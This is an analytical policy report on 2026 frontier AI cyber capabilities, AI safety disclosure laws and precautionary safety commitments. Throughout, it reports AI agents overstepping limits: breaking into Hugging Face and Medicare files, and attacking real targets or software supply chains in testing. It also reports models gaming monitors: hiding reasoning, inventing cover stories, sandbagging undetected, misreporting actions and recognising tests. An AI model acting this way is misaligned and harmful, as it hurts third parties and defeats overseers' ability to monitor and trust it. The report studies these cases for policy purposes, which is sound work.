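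OpenAI gave more than one explanation for these measures. In July its agents had broken into Hugging Face during a security test. The company told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically" (Fortune, 2026). Two weeks later, OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had paused training after the break-in to make its training systems more secure. Both the break-in and the test results were reasons to improve security, so even OpenAI may not know how much each contributed. Fortune also notes that OpenAI's safety framework had committed the company to pausing development if a model reached the Critical threshold.

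The new precautions were burdensome. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20 per cent to the computing needed for the monitored work. Staff had to pause an activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alarm was false. Outsiders have only OpenAI's word for these figures, but a company that only wanted to appear careful could have chosen easier precautions.

OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August and declared on 1 September that Astra met the Critical threshold. By then it had much stronger evidence than in early August. Astra scored 100 per cent on a test of whether it could build attacks from known flaws. OpenAI thought the model might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 recent flaws. Astra did much better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and discovered and used two zero-day vulnerabilities,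 which OpenAI began reporting to the maintainers. In separate expert-led tests, Astra produced working attacks on a well-protected browser and operating system.

The threshold refers to "many" well-protected systems, and OpenAI described successful attacks on only a few. The company may have had unpublished evidence, but the designation still seems to have involved some judgement.

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September and limited its most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers, with wider access for defenders to follow. The company reported that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of a set of jailbreak attempts on cyber topics, compared with 59 per cent for Sol. It also warned that its monitors would sometimes stop legitimate work. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* notes that the monitors could stop work unrelated to security, and that the limits would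 keep some agencies and businesses from fixing their security weaknesses.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release, disclosed that Astra was better than Sol at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning, which OpenAI's monitors read as a safeguard. Astra also succeeded when OpenAI instructed it to do badly on a test without getting caught. OpenAI had little commercial reason to advertise this problem. The disclosure is useful because readers learn that an important safeguard has become weaker, but not how to defeat it.

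Anthropic published most of its evidence on the first day and then widened access over several months. OpenAI first gave only a warning, then published the evidence, and then released the product. OpenAI told defenders sooner after the discovery than Anthropic did, but gave them less time and less information before the general release.

### What independent testers found

The AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview in two ways. The first required it to break into deliberately weak systems and retrieve hidden pieces of text. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos succeeded 73 per cent of the time on expert-level tasks, averaged over five runs. No model could complete any task at that level before April 2025.

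The second kind of test measures whether a model can combine many steps. AISI built two simulated networks, one resembling a company's office network and the other an industrial site. The attack on the office network is the 32-step exercise that AISI later used on open models. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) gives the results for a newer version of Mythos Preview, and Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives those for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

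| Model | Completed the office attack | Completed the industrial attack |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 attempts | Never |
| Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 | Never |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 | Never |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

Ten attempts are too few to rank these models precisely. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 7 and 65 per cent. The average number of steps completed is more informative. In April, Mythos completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, and Opus 4.6, the next best model at the time, averaged 16.

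AISI concluded that Mythos could at least attack small, weakly defended networks once it had been given access. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended networks, because its simulations had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. But the tests may have understated what Mythos can do, because its results were still improving when it reached AISI's spending limit.

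According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, AISI estimated in November 2025 that models' cyber capabilities doubled every eight months. It shortened the estimate to 4.7 months in February, and then Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded the new trend. AISI did not yet know whether this was a lasting change or a single jump.

Outsiders checked both Astra's ability and its behaviour. The security company Irregular tested it on current software and hardware without planting any flaws for it to find. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports large gains on easy, medium and hard challenges, but Astra solved none of the elite ones. These results are consistent with a big improvement, but they leave some doubt about how far Astra is beyond the Critical threshold.

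AISI tested whether Astra would attack targets that nobody had told it to attack. In simulations, Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other programs rely on, more often than earlier OpenAI models did. AISI published this result on 28 September, more than three weeks after OpenAI released the model.

OpenAI's own tests, by contrast, had found fewer problems with Astra than with Sol. OpenAI gave both models very hard tasks and a tempting opportunity to attack the surrounding security systems. Sol tried to do so in 56 per cent of the tests and Astra never did. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that, in a simulation of 54,218 ordinary coding tasks, Astra's behaviour raised 34 serious flags and Sol's raised 73.

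These results can all be true, because a model may behave well in one setting and badly in another. OpenAI had trained Astra to respect security restrictions after the Hugging Face break-in, and it based its test on that incident. OpenAI had become more careful about its claims even before AISI published. On 9 September it revised the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to warn that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable everywhere.

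Giving outsiders access for testing also carries risk. In July, AISI ran seven models through 122 attempts on two simulated networks. Two of the models reached beyond the simulation and took 19 actions to try to compromise real people and organisations, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Researchers traced all 19 to a few connected behaviours, so the count exaggerates the number of separate problems. AISI worked with the software site GitHub to clean up and notify affected users.

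### What the announcements caused

When Anthropic announced Mythos in April, it gave defenders access to the model, and the repairs they made with it are the clearest effect of the announcement. The announcement also started an argument about whether Anthropic was exaggerating. The law firm Stephenson Harwood writes that governments disagreed about Mythos but thought they needed independent verification. AISI was able to supply some within days of the announcement because it had early access.

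Rival products are a weaker case. Kutuzov recounts in *Particularly dangerous* that about a week after the announcement, OpenAI announced a model that it considered too dangerous to release to everyone. No company can train such a model in a week, so OpenAI must already have been close to having one. Anthropic's announcement may still have affected when OpenAI announced its model and how it described it. In AISI's later comparison on expert-level tasks, GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4 per cent and Mythos Preview 68.6 per cent.

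Kutuzov also cites a Bloomberg report that unauthorised users had gained access to Mythos. The publicity may have attracted them, though the leak in March had already revealed the model's existence. They would still have needed a way in, and each additional partner gives a company more accounts to protect. Vetting reduces the number of people who can misuse a model only if the company can keep everyone else out.

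The June order came more than two months after the announcement, and its immediate cause was the Amazon researchers' report. Anthropic's warnings about Mythos may have made officials quicker to see a jailbreak as a threat to national security. But the company and the administration were already in conflict. In March the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic had challenged the label in court.

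American lawmakers stepped up work on an "AI Kill Switch" bill in August, around the time of the Astra warning. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), an article that Congressman Ted Lieu republished, connects the concern to security incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI's announcement probably added to the pressure, but the incidents would have created much of it anyway.

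### Was it marketing?

Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public in 2026, and a model that seems dangerous also seems impressive. Kutuzov asks whether the announcements were meant to attract investors. News Anyway reports that on 1 June, the day before it expanded Glasswing, Anthropic announced that it had filed confidentially for a share sale. The limited launch of Mythos also brought Anthropic some of the world's largest companies as customers, since partners would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens after using up their free credits.

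A commercial motive is plausible, but it does not make the claims false. AISI had no stake in the share sale, and it found a real improvement. The programmer Simon Willison argues in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* (2026) that the institute's results support Anthropic's claims. He also quotes Drew Breunig, who infers from the results that if a model keeps finding flaws for as long as somebody pays for it to search, defenders have to outspend attackers. On that view, early access was valuable to defenders whatever Anthropic's reasons for granting it.

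Quinn draws a more sceptical conclusion from the same tests, because AISI could not show that Mythos threatens well-defended systems. In *Mythos or mirage*, Jowers (2026) warns security teams to look past the marketing and consider the extra work and risk that such a tool brings them. These objections are compatible with AISI's finding that Mythos was better than its predecessors, but they weaken the claim that it can break into anything.

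Sceptics also doubt that Mythos was special, because smaller models can find similar flaws. Anthropic gave this view some support in June, when it reported that weaker models could reproduce everything in the Amazon report. But those flaws were minor, and a tester who already knows where a flaw is can skip the hardest part of the search by pointing a weaker model towards it. The Decoder reports that in a test on roughly a thousand open-source projects, Mythos Preview took full control of ten fully patched programs, while Opus 4.6 did so with one. Anthropic ran that test itself, but AISI's results are consistent with it.

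GPT-5.5 is better evidence for the sceptics. It roughly matched Mythos Preview on AISI's tests within weeks, so Anthropic's lead was short. The short lead weakens the claim that the world faced a unique danger, but it also means defenders had little time, which was Anthropic's reason for giving them the model early.

### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September OpenAI said it had dropped plans to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. The model was better than its predecessor at finishing complicated tasks, but it was more likely to go beyond what a user had authorised, and in some tests it did not accurately report what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

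OpenAI had been trying to make the model less "lazy", meaning less likely to stop before finishing a task. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports Jain's view that it is hard to train a model to push through obstacles without also training it to push through limits. When an agent is blocked, it has to know whether to look for a way through or ask.

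Restricting access would not have solved this problem, because a model that exceeds its instructions can do harm even when its user is trustworthy. Anthropic could reduce the danger from Mythos Preview by choosing trustworthy users, but OpenAI had to change its model or withhold it. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, OpenAI kept the underlying model for later versions of GPT-6 and planned to find out what had gone wrong.

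The decision was easy to reverse, since OpenAI could still release the model after repairing it, but it left open the question of the company's own use. Jain said OpenAI sets a particularly high bar for models it releases to users, but its agents had already broken into Hugging Face and other outside systems with no customer involved.

### Models that stay inside the company

Anthropic had described a model of this kind, "Model 2", in a 186-page report in August. The model performed noticeably better than Mythos 5 on many internal tasks, and Anthropic used it heavily for programming and generating data but had no plans to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026). Anthropic also argued in the report that it did not need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards set out there, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*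 (2026).

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 24 November 2026) drew on more than two dozen people familiar with debates at the two companies. They said that many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their newest internal models. Some of these employees wanted to keep future frontier models inside the companies, and others wanted to stop training new ones.

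The sources were anonymous, so readers cannot tell how widely employees share these views. Mills also reports that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or invent a cover story for the people monitoring them. OpenAI had published a milder version of that finding in September, based mostly on tests in which it told Astra to evade its monitors. The new claim is more worrying because it does not seem to be limited to such tests, but Mills's sources gave no figures that outsiders could check.

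OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The spokesperson said the company's responsibility starts in training and includes how its own staff use a model. Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training for one recent model to improve security.

The summer's events support Anthropic's point. According to Mills, unreleased models were behind the Hugging Face break-in. Keeping a model internal prevents strangers from misusing it, but the model may still have access to the company's code and computers and to the internet. The AI Futures Project had made a similar argument about models that do AI research.

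Some people favour a compromise like Claude Security, in which outsiders get a model's results through products for business, science or mathematics. Customers would share in the benefits and have fewer ways to misuse the model. But the company would still have to train and run the model, and researchers warn in Business Today's *Stop training new models* that internal testing and use carry risks too. Such products might even increase those risks by giving the company a commercial reason to keep building models it cannot safely release.

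IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* reports that Texas congressman Greg Casar responded by saying Americans deserve to hear directly from the worried employees. The public had learned about Model 2 because Anthropic chose to describe it, and about the employees' fears because some of them talked to a journalist.

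## What must a developer report, to whom and how soon?

Since January 2026, California law has required the largest AI developers to disclose some information they could previously keep private. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that apply from 2027, and the European Union has had rules for the most capable general-purpose models since August 2025.

### What the laws require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its heaviest duties fall on "large" developers, whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) rewrote that state's RAISE Act to resemble SB 53, and the governor signed the final version on 27 March, according to the law firm Davis Polk (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial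 Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, followed on 6 July. It differs from the other two mainly in requiring an annual independent audit, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

The EU's AI Act is binding. Developers of general-purpose models can show that they comply with it by signing and following the Act's voluntary code of practice.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) | EU (AI Act and code) |
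|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large developers publish one and follow it | The same | The same | Signatories send it to the EU's AI Office and publish a summary where the risk calls for it |
| Report on a new model | Public, by the day of release | The same | The same, with risk summaries in machine-readable form | To the AI Office, normally before release, with a public summary where the risk calls for it |
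| Incident report | Within 15 days, to the Office of Emergency Services | Within 72 hours, to an office in the Department of Financial Services | Within 72 hours, to the emergency agency and the attorney general | "Without undue delay" under the Act; 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year | No general audit; the code calls for outside evaluators, with exceptions |
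| Permitted redactions | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, other legal duties | The same | The same | Public summaries may omit security details and sensitive commercial information |
| Maximum penalty for a false statement | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | The same as New York | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for misleading the regulator |
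| In force | Since 1 January 2026 | **Not yet:** from 1 January 2027 | **Not yet:** from 1 January 2027, with the framework and audit from 1 January 2028 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |

All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. In that case, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents and avoid false statements, but the civil penalties in the table apply only to large developers.

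Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three state laws amount to a national standard, because developers offer the same models in those states as everywhere else.

Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* notes that Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing the model's safety results, and that OpenAI released GPT-4.1 with no system card. A large developer that did either today with a model above the computing threshold would break California law, which requires it to publish a model report.

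The report is due when a developer "deploys" a model, which means making it available to a third party for use, modification or copying. Publishing the weights counts, as does giving business partners restricted access, but providing the model to someone mainly to develop or evaluate it does not. Anthropic's partners had used Mythos Preview for several weeks before its system card appeared in April. Whether that card was on time under SB 53 could depend on whether the partners were mainly testing the model.

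A developer does not have to report publicly on a model it uses only internally. But a large developer sends the Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. A risk is catastrophic here if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. According to a California State Assembly analysis, amendments to the bill removed these assessments from the public disclosure requirements, so for models like Model 2 the public still depends on what a company chooses to disclose.

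### How a published promise becomes binding

SB 53 requires a large developer to write and publish its own framework and to comply with it, but does not specify how safe a model has to be. The attorney general can seek a penalty if the developer doesn't comply.

Suppose a laboratory promises in its framework that two outside teams will test every model that crosses its cyber threshold. If it releases such a model after only one team has tested it, it breaks the law, even if the model proves harmless. A rival that promises only to "consider outside testing where appropriate" could release the same model with no outside test and comply. The law therefore gives companies a reason to promise less. It limits this by requiring every framework to address ten subjects, including thresholds, outside assessment and internal use, but a company can address a subject in very few words. A company can also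 revise its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

Fortune reported a complaint of this kind in February 2026. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, which the company was treating as High for cybersecurity. According to the group, OpenAI's framework required safeguards at that level against misbehaviour by the model itself, and the company had released the model without them. OpenAI denied breaking the law. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had meant those safeguards only for models that could also act on their own for long periods. The dispute was over the meaning of one passage, which suggests how much a company can gain from vague wording. The Midas Project could not take the matter to court itself, because only the attorney general can sue for the penalty.

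The penalty is also small. For a company that only just counts as large, $1 million is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue. The Assembly's analysis says that an earlier version of the bill allowed a $10 million penalty. A public finding that a company had broken its own safety rules would probably hurt it more than the fine.

SB 53 separately forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The ban covers exaggeration as well as false reassurance, so a laboratory could break the law by calling its model catastrophically dangerous to impress investors when it knew its tests showed otherwise. The ban does not apply to good-faith statements that were reasonable at the time, which leaves room for precautionary announcements. When OpenAI said in August that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, it was reporting uncertainty, so later tests showing that Astra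 was weaker would not have made the statement false.

### What a developer may black out

A developer may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets or public safety, among other reasons. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. Readers can then at least see whether the developer claims a commercial or a safety reason, which the voluntary reporting tiers for biology do not let them do. But the developer only has to describe its redactions as far as those same concerns allow, so it may say very little about the most sensitive passages.

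From 2028, Illinois will let an auditor check that a developer's redactions are honest by reading the unredacted version of every published document. The developer can require the auditor to read on its premises and take no notes. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The auditor checks whether the company followed its framework and the law's other publication rules, not whether its models are safe, so a company with a weak framework could pass.

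The EU's code goes further towards testing the models themselves, since it calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* criticises the code for not explaining what this means in practice. The paper matches its own three levels of access to the three standards the code mentions: best practice, the state of the art, and more innovative methods. On that reading, a developer could meet the lowest standard by letting evaluators query the model, even if it told them very little about it.

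Employees are another check on developers. California and Illinois forbid developers to punish employees who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities or to a responsible manager, but only if the employees' job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. These laws do not protect reports to journalists, so the employees who told Mills about their companies' internal models could not have relied on them for those conversations.

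### What investors and customers can demand

Anthropic announced in June that it had filed confidentially for a share sale. A company must make such a filing public at least 15 days before it starts presenting the shares to investors. The prospectus must describe the main risks to the business, which for an AI developer would plausibly include misuse of its models, government orders like the one in June, and lawsuits over break-ins.

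A false statement in a prospectus is much more expensive than one in a safety framework. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought the shares can sue over a material misstatement or a misleading omission, and the company can be liable even if it acted in good faith. Suppose a company sells 100 million shares at $100 each and the price falls to $90 when buyers learn that it concealed a serious safety failure. The damages could reach $1 billion, a thousand times California's maximum penalty for one violation, unless the company proved that something else caused the fall.

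Securities law, however, protects investors, who care about different facts from the people whose computers a model might attack. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important, so a dangerous ability that threatens other people but is unlikely to affect profits may not qualify. Listed companies also have no general duty to disclose every material fact. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that pure silence does not violate the main anti-fraud rule, although a half-truth can.

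American listed companies must report a material cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. The rule covers incidents affecting the company's own systems and data, so the theft of a model's weights could trigger it, but an AI agent breaking into another company's systems might not.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices whether or not a company has listed its shares. If a laboratory told customers that it monitored its agents around the clock when it did not, the FTC could treat the claim as deception. An FTC official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September 2026 that the agency had opened an industry-wide inquiry covering Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories. Opening an inquiry does not mean the FTC has found that any of them deceived anyone.

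### Three sets of break-ins against the deadlines

In 2026 AI agents gained access to other people's systems in at least three cases that their developers or victims later disclosed:

- **Hugging Face.** OpenAI's agents broke in between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face told the public on 16 July, before anyone had established whose agents they were. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July.
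- **Anthropic's models.** On 30 July Anthropic publicly disclosed breaches that dated back to April, at least 13 weeks earlier.
- **Australian Medicare files.** An OpenAI agent accessed non-public files on 18 June. OpenAI learned of it in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 12 weeks after the access.

California's reporting duty was in force throughout, but it probably did not cover most of this. SB 53 defines four kinds of "critical safety incident". The first is death or bodily injury after someone tampers with or steals a model's weights. The second is death or bodily injury after a developer loses control of a model. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

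Reading private files causes no physical injury, so the Medicare case could count only under the fourth heading. The Hugging Face break-in fits that heading better, but lawyers could argue over whether the agents deceived OpenAI and whether the security test they were taking was exempt. According to the Assembly's analysis, amendments narrowed some of the categories to incidents that cause actual harm. Officials therefore don't have to read about every near miss, but a developer may also have no duty to tell the state when it discovers that its agents have broken into a stranger's computers.

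If the Hugging Face break-in had counted as a reportable incident, California's 15 days would have run from 20 July to 4 August, and a 72-hour deadline like New York's would have fallen on 23 July. The EU's code allows five days for serious cybersecurity breaches, so the deadline would have been 25 July if the case fell under EU rules. Reports to the AI Office are confidential, so outsiders could not easily tell whether a company had met that deadline.

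In the Medicare case, OpenAI told the government between 10 and 40 days after learning of the access, depending on when in August it found out. That would miss a 72-hour deadline, but it would meet a 15-day deadline if OpenAI found out on or after 26 August. OpenAI took longer, between 44 and 74 days, to notice the access in the first place. None of the state deadlines limits that period, because they all run from when the developer discovers the incident or has good reason to believe it happened. A company that monitors its agents badly therefore has more time after an incident to report it than one that monitors them well. The state reports include the date of the incident, so officials could see the delay and ask about it.

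The state AI laws also do not require a developer to warn the victim. The Australian government could check what an agent had read only after somebody told it to look, and a confidential form filed with a Californian office would not have alerted it. A short deadline for telling the affected organisation, with a longer one for the full report, would suit such cases better. When Hugging Face was attacked, it spoke before the developer did, and for four days it had to describe the attack without knowing where it came from.

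### Telling someone before the release

METR, like the AI Futures Project, argues that a powerful model can endanger the public before its release. It wants developers to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use, and to forecast what their next models will be able to do. It adds that training is harder to undo than hosting, because someone can still steal the stored weights after a company switches off the service.

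In 2024 sixteen companies promised to assess risks "before and during training" where appropriate, and to share details with governments when publication would be too risky. In *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*, Belfield (2025) lists what a company could usefully report at those stages. It could state when training will start and end, how much computing it will use, what kinds of data go in, what capabilities it expects and which thresholds they might approach. It could also say where the computers are, how it protects them, who will test the model and how long they will have.

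Governments could use the dates to have evaluators ready, and schools or job centres could prepare for what the model might change. The list also lets readers check a company's claims against each other. Suppose a laboratory says it expects to use 5 × 10^25 operations, half the threshold in the state laws, and that it will run 100,000 chips for 90 days. If each chip can do 10^15 operations a second and works at 40 per cent of that speed, the total is about 3 × 10^26, six times the stated figure and three times the threshold. An official could then ask the laboratory about the difference, which may have a good explanation, such as some of the chips being used for other work.

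The EU's AI Act already requires a small part of this reporting. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it takes more than 10^25 floating-point operations. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed that threshold, so the notice may be due before training ends.

Forecasts of a model's abilities are the weakest item on Belfield's list. He accepts that training produces surprises, so he wants companies to explain how they will watch for them. A forecast is still useful when it is wrong, because if a model greatly exceeds it, the developer and the government have a reason to examine the model again before release.

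The harder case is a dangerous ability that turns up partway through. Peter Wildeford of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy told Transformer that the public deserves to hear closer to the time when a company notices such an ability. METR is more cautious and compares the problem with zero-day flaws, which responsible researchers do not announce at once. The two positions are compatible if different people hear at different times. In the case of the model that finds flaws in image libraries, the laboratory could do the following:

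1. Within days, tell a government coordinator which ability it found, how strong the evidence is and who can use the model.
2. Give other developers a description of the ability, so that they can test their own models, but withhold the techniques that bring it out.
3. Give maintainers the particular flaws, with the usual deadlines.
4. Tell the public that the ability exists by a date fixed at the start, unless the coordinator records a reason for more time.

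Belfield suggests easing companies' antitrust worries about exchanges like the second step by sharing only necessary information or by passing it through a third party or the government. The fourth step needs a date for the same reason that software disclosure does.

### What could go wrong with early warnings

A commenter on the Transformer article complained that calls for transparency had become a mantra, and asked how laboratories could share results without leaking them to rivals or hostile states. Confidentiality rules help, but the risk of a leak still grows with the number of readers. The best protection is to leave out whatever an attacker could use. Officials deciding whether to warn power companies need to know what the model can do and how certain the laboratory is, but they rarely need the instructions that prove the capability.

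Reporting can also expose trade secrets. A competitor that knows when a training run will end can guess the release date and hurry its own product, and one that knows the computing budget can estimate costs. Belfield replies that companies can give governments the details they cannot publish, and that the size of a very large computing site is becoming hard to hide because its power supply is visible to satellites. He is less concerned about paperwork, because a company already has to work out these facts before spending a fortune on training. His reply is persuasive for dates and computing power, but less so for training data. Disclosing details of that data might help copyright holders sue, and a company could call them commercially sensitive whether or not they deserved protection.

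Officials may also receive more reports than they can investigate. Suppose an office can investigate 100 reports a year. A broad reporting duty brings in 400, of which 8 describe something serious, while a narrow duty brings in 10, of which 2 are serious. If the office picks reports at random, it will find on average 2 of the 8 serious ones under the broad duty, the same number as under the narrow one. The broad duty is better only if the office can quickly sort urgent reports from routine ones. This favors short standard forms and staff who understand the tests over simply widening the definition of an incident.

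The most difficult objection is that the government itself may misuse what developers report. An agency that learns of a powerful cyber model before anyone else may prefer to use it rather than warn the owners of vulnerable systems. When the NSA asked IBM to keep its attack on ciphers secret, it protected an American intelligence method but left other designers exposed. The state laws do not remove this temptation, because their definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity of the federal government and they let officials pass incident reports to federal agencies. An administration in conflict with a company could also use the company's confidential warnings as a pretext to restrict it. Companies that fear this will report as little as the law allows.

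Sending each warning to more than one body makes it harder for a single agency to bury or exploit it. Illinois requires developers to report incidents to both its emergency agency and its attorney general, although both belong to the same state. A law could also require officials to record what they did with a warning and publish that record after a fixed time. More recipients make a leak more likely, so the case for adding them is strongest when the warning contains no instructions for causing harm.

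## How can a laboratory justify a public commitment when the evidence is uncertain?

A company that wanted only to avoid penalties under California's law would promise very little in its safety framework. Promising more takes away some of a company's freedom before it knows how dangerous its next models will be or what its rivals will do.

### Why promise anything?

A promise lets a laboratory's leaders bind themselves in advance. In January they can calmly agree to hold back any dangerous model until it has certain safeguards. By June such a model may be finished, a rival may have launched something similar, and customers may be waiting. Without the promise, they will easily find reasons to think the safeguards can wait.

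A promise also lets other people make plans. An engineer may accept a job, a legislator may decide that a new law is not urgent, and a rival may adopt the same rule because it no longer fears losing customers. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that many of the company's recruits joined because they knew it for some responsible practice.

Anthropic (2026) credits its own safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, with changing practice both inside the company and at other laboratories. To meet the policy's requirements, staff built better filters against requests about chemical and biological weapons. Within months of the first version in September 2023, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks. Anthropic is judging its own work, but the other companies' frameworks are public.

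Such promises have a problem economists call time inconsistency. A plan that is best when you announce it may no longer be best when you have to carry it out. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gives the example of a government that wants nobody to live on a flood plain and says it will not build dams there. Once people have built houses there, the government will want to protect them. People who foresee this build the houses, even if the government meant what it said.

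Suppose a laboratory promises to pause if a dangerous model arrives, and the promise brings it benefits worth 30, in recruits and public trust. There is a 25 per cent chance that it will have to pause and lose 60 by doing so. The expected loss is 15, so the promise is worth making. But if the dangerous model arrives, the laboratory has already had its 30. If it would lose only 40 in trust by breaking the promise, it will do that rather than lose 60 by pausing. Anyone who foresees this will not trust the promise in the first place.

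The laboratory can solve this by making its loss from a breach greater than 60, for instance by supporting a law with real penalties or letting an outsider judge whether it has complied. It can also make a less demanding promise that it would still want to keep when the time came.

A laboratory can withdraw a promise quickly, but by then an engineer may have turned down other jobs because of it, and a legislator may have put off acting for a year. People also learn that the laboratory's promises can change. The laboratory may regain their trust by keeping later promises, but that takes years, and no announcement can speed it up.

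### When a 2 per cent chance is enough

A laboratory can justify acting before it has proved that a model is dangerous. Suppose safeguards cost $1 million and would avoid $50 million of harm if the model turned out to be dangerous. If *p* is the probability that it is, the safeguards save $50*p* million on average, so they are worth having when *p* is above 2 per cent. A laboratory that waited until danger was more likely than not would delay the safeguards until their expected saving was 25 times their cost.

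A laboratory may still need safeguards after a model passes a safety test. Suppose it initially sees a 10 per cent chance that its model is dangerous, and runs a test that misses 30 per cent of dangerous models and never flags a harmless one. If the model passes, the probability of danger falls to 0.03 ÷ 0.93, or about 3.2 per cent, and the laboratory should still apply the safeguards.

The threshold doubles to 4 per cent if the safeguards would stop only half of the harm, or rises to 20 per cent if they cost 10 instead of 1. Weak evidence can therefore justify a cheap precaution but not an expensive one, and a laboratory that promises to act on weak evidence should expect difficulty keeping that promise when the precautions become expensive.

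### What 300 clean trials show

Suppose the laboratory sends its model 300 forbidden requests and the safeguards stop every one. If the true failure rate were 1 per cent, the chance of stopping all 300 would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5 per cent. The laboratory can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 per cent. This limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of requests.

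That may not be good enough, because a failure rate just under 1 per cent means almost 10,000 failures if people send the model a million such requests. To bring the limit down to one in 10,000, the laboratory would need about 30,000 trials without a failure. The 1 per cent is a limit on the failure rate, whereas the 2 per cent in the previous example was the chance that the model is dangerous at all.

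The calculation works only if the trials are independent and resemble what will happen after release. They often do not:

- **Attackers choose their requests.** If one attempt in 200 succeeds, 300 random trials have a 22 per cent chance of finding nothing. An attacker who can make 1,000 such attempts has a 99 per cent chance of getting through.
- **Testers repeat themselves.** If the 300 requests are rewordings of ten basic ones, the laboratory may have learned little more than it would from ten trials. The limit for ten trials is 26 per cent.
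- **The model may recognise a test.** A model that behaves well only when it detects a test can pass any number of them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says the company can offer no guarantees about a technology that may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate testing.
- **The product changes.** Users may connect the model to tools that the testers did not have.

The choice of trials also explains how Astra could behave well in OpenAI's own test and badly in the AI Security Institute's.

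### Treating a model as dangerous because nobody can rule it out

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) made precautionary designation a rule. The company had to show that a model was far enough below each capability threshold or act as though the model had crossed it. It therefore had to add safeguards whenever the evidence was inconclusive.

One of Anthropic's thresholds concerned people with a basic technical education, such as a science degree, who wanted to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic asked how much further such people could get with a model than with the online resources of 2023, assuming they had funding and up to a year. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it could not rule out that the model gave them significant help, so it applied its stricter ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) safeguards without having established that they were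 necessary. These included filters on users' requests and the model's answers, and better protection of the model's weights against theft by non-state attackers.

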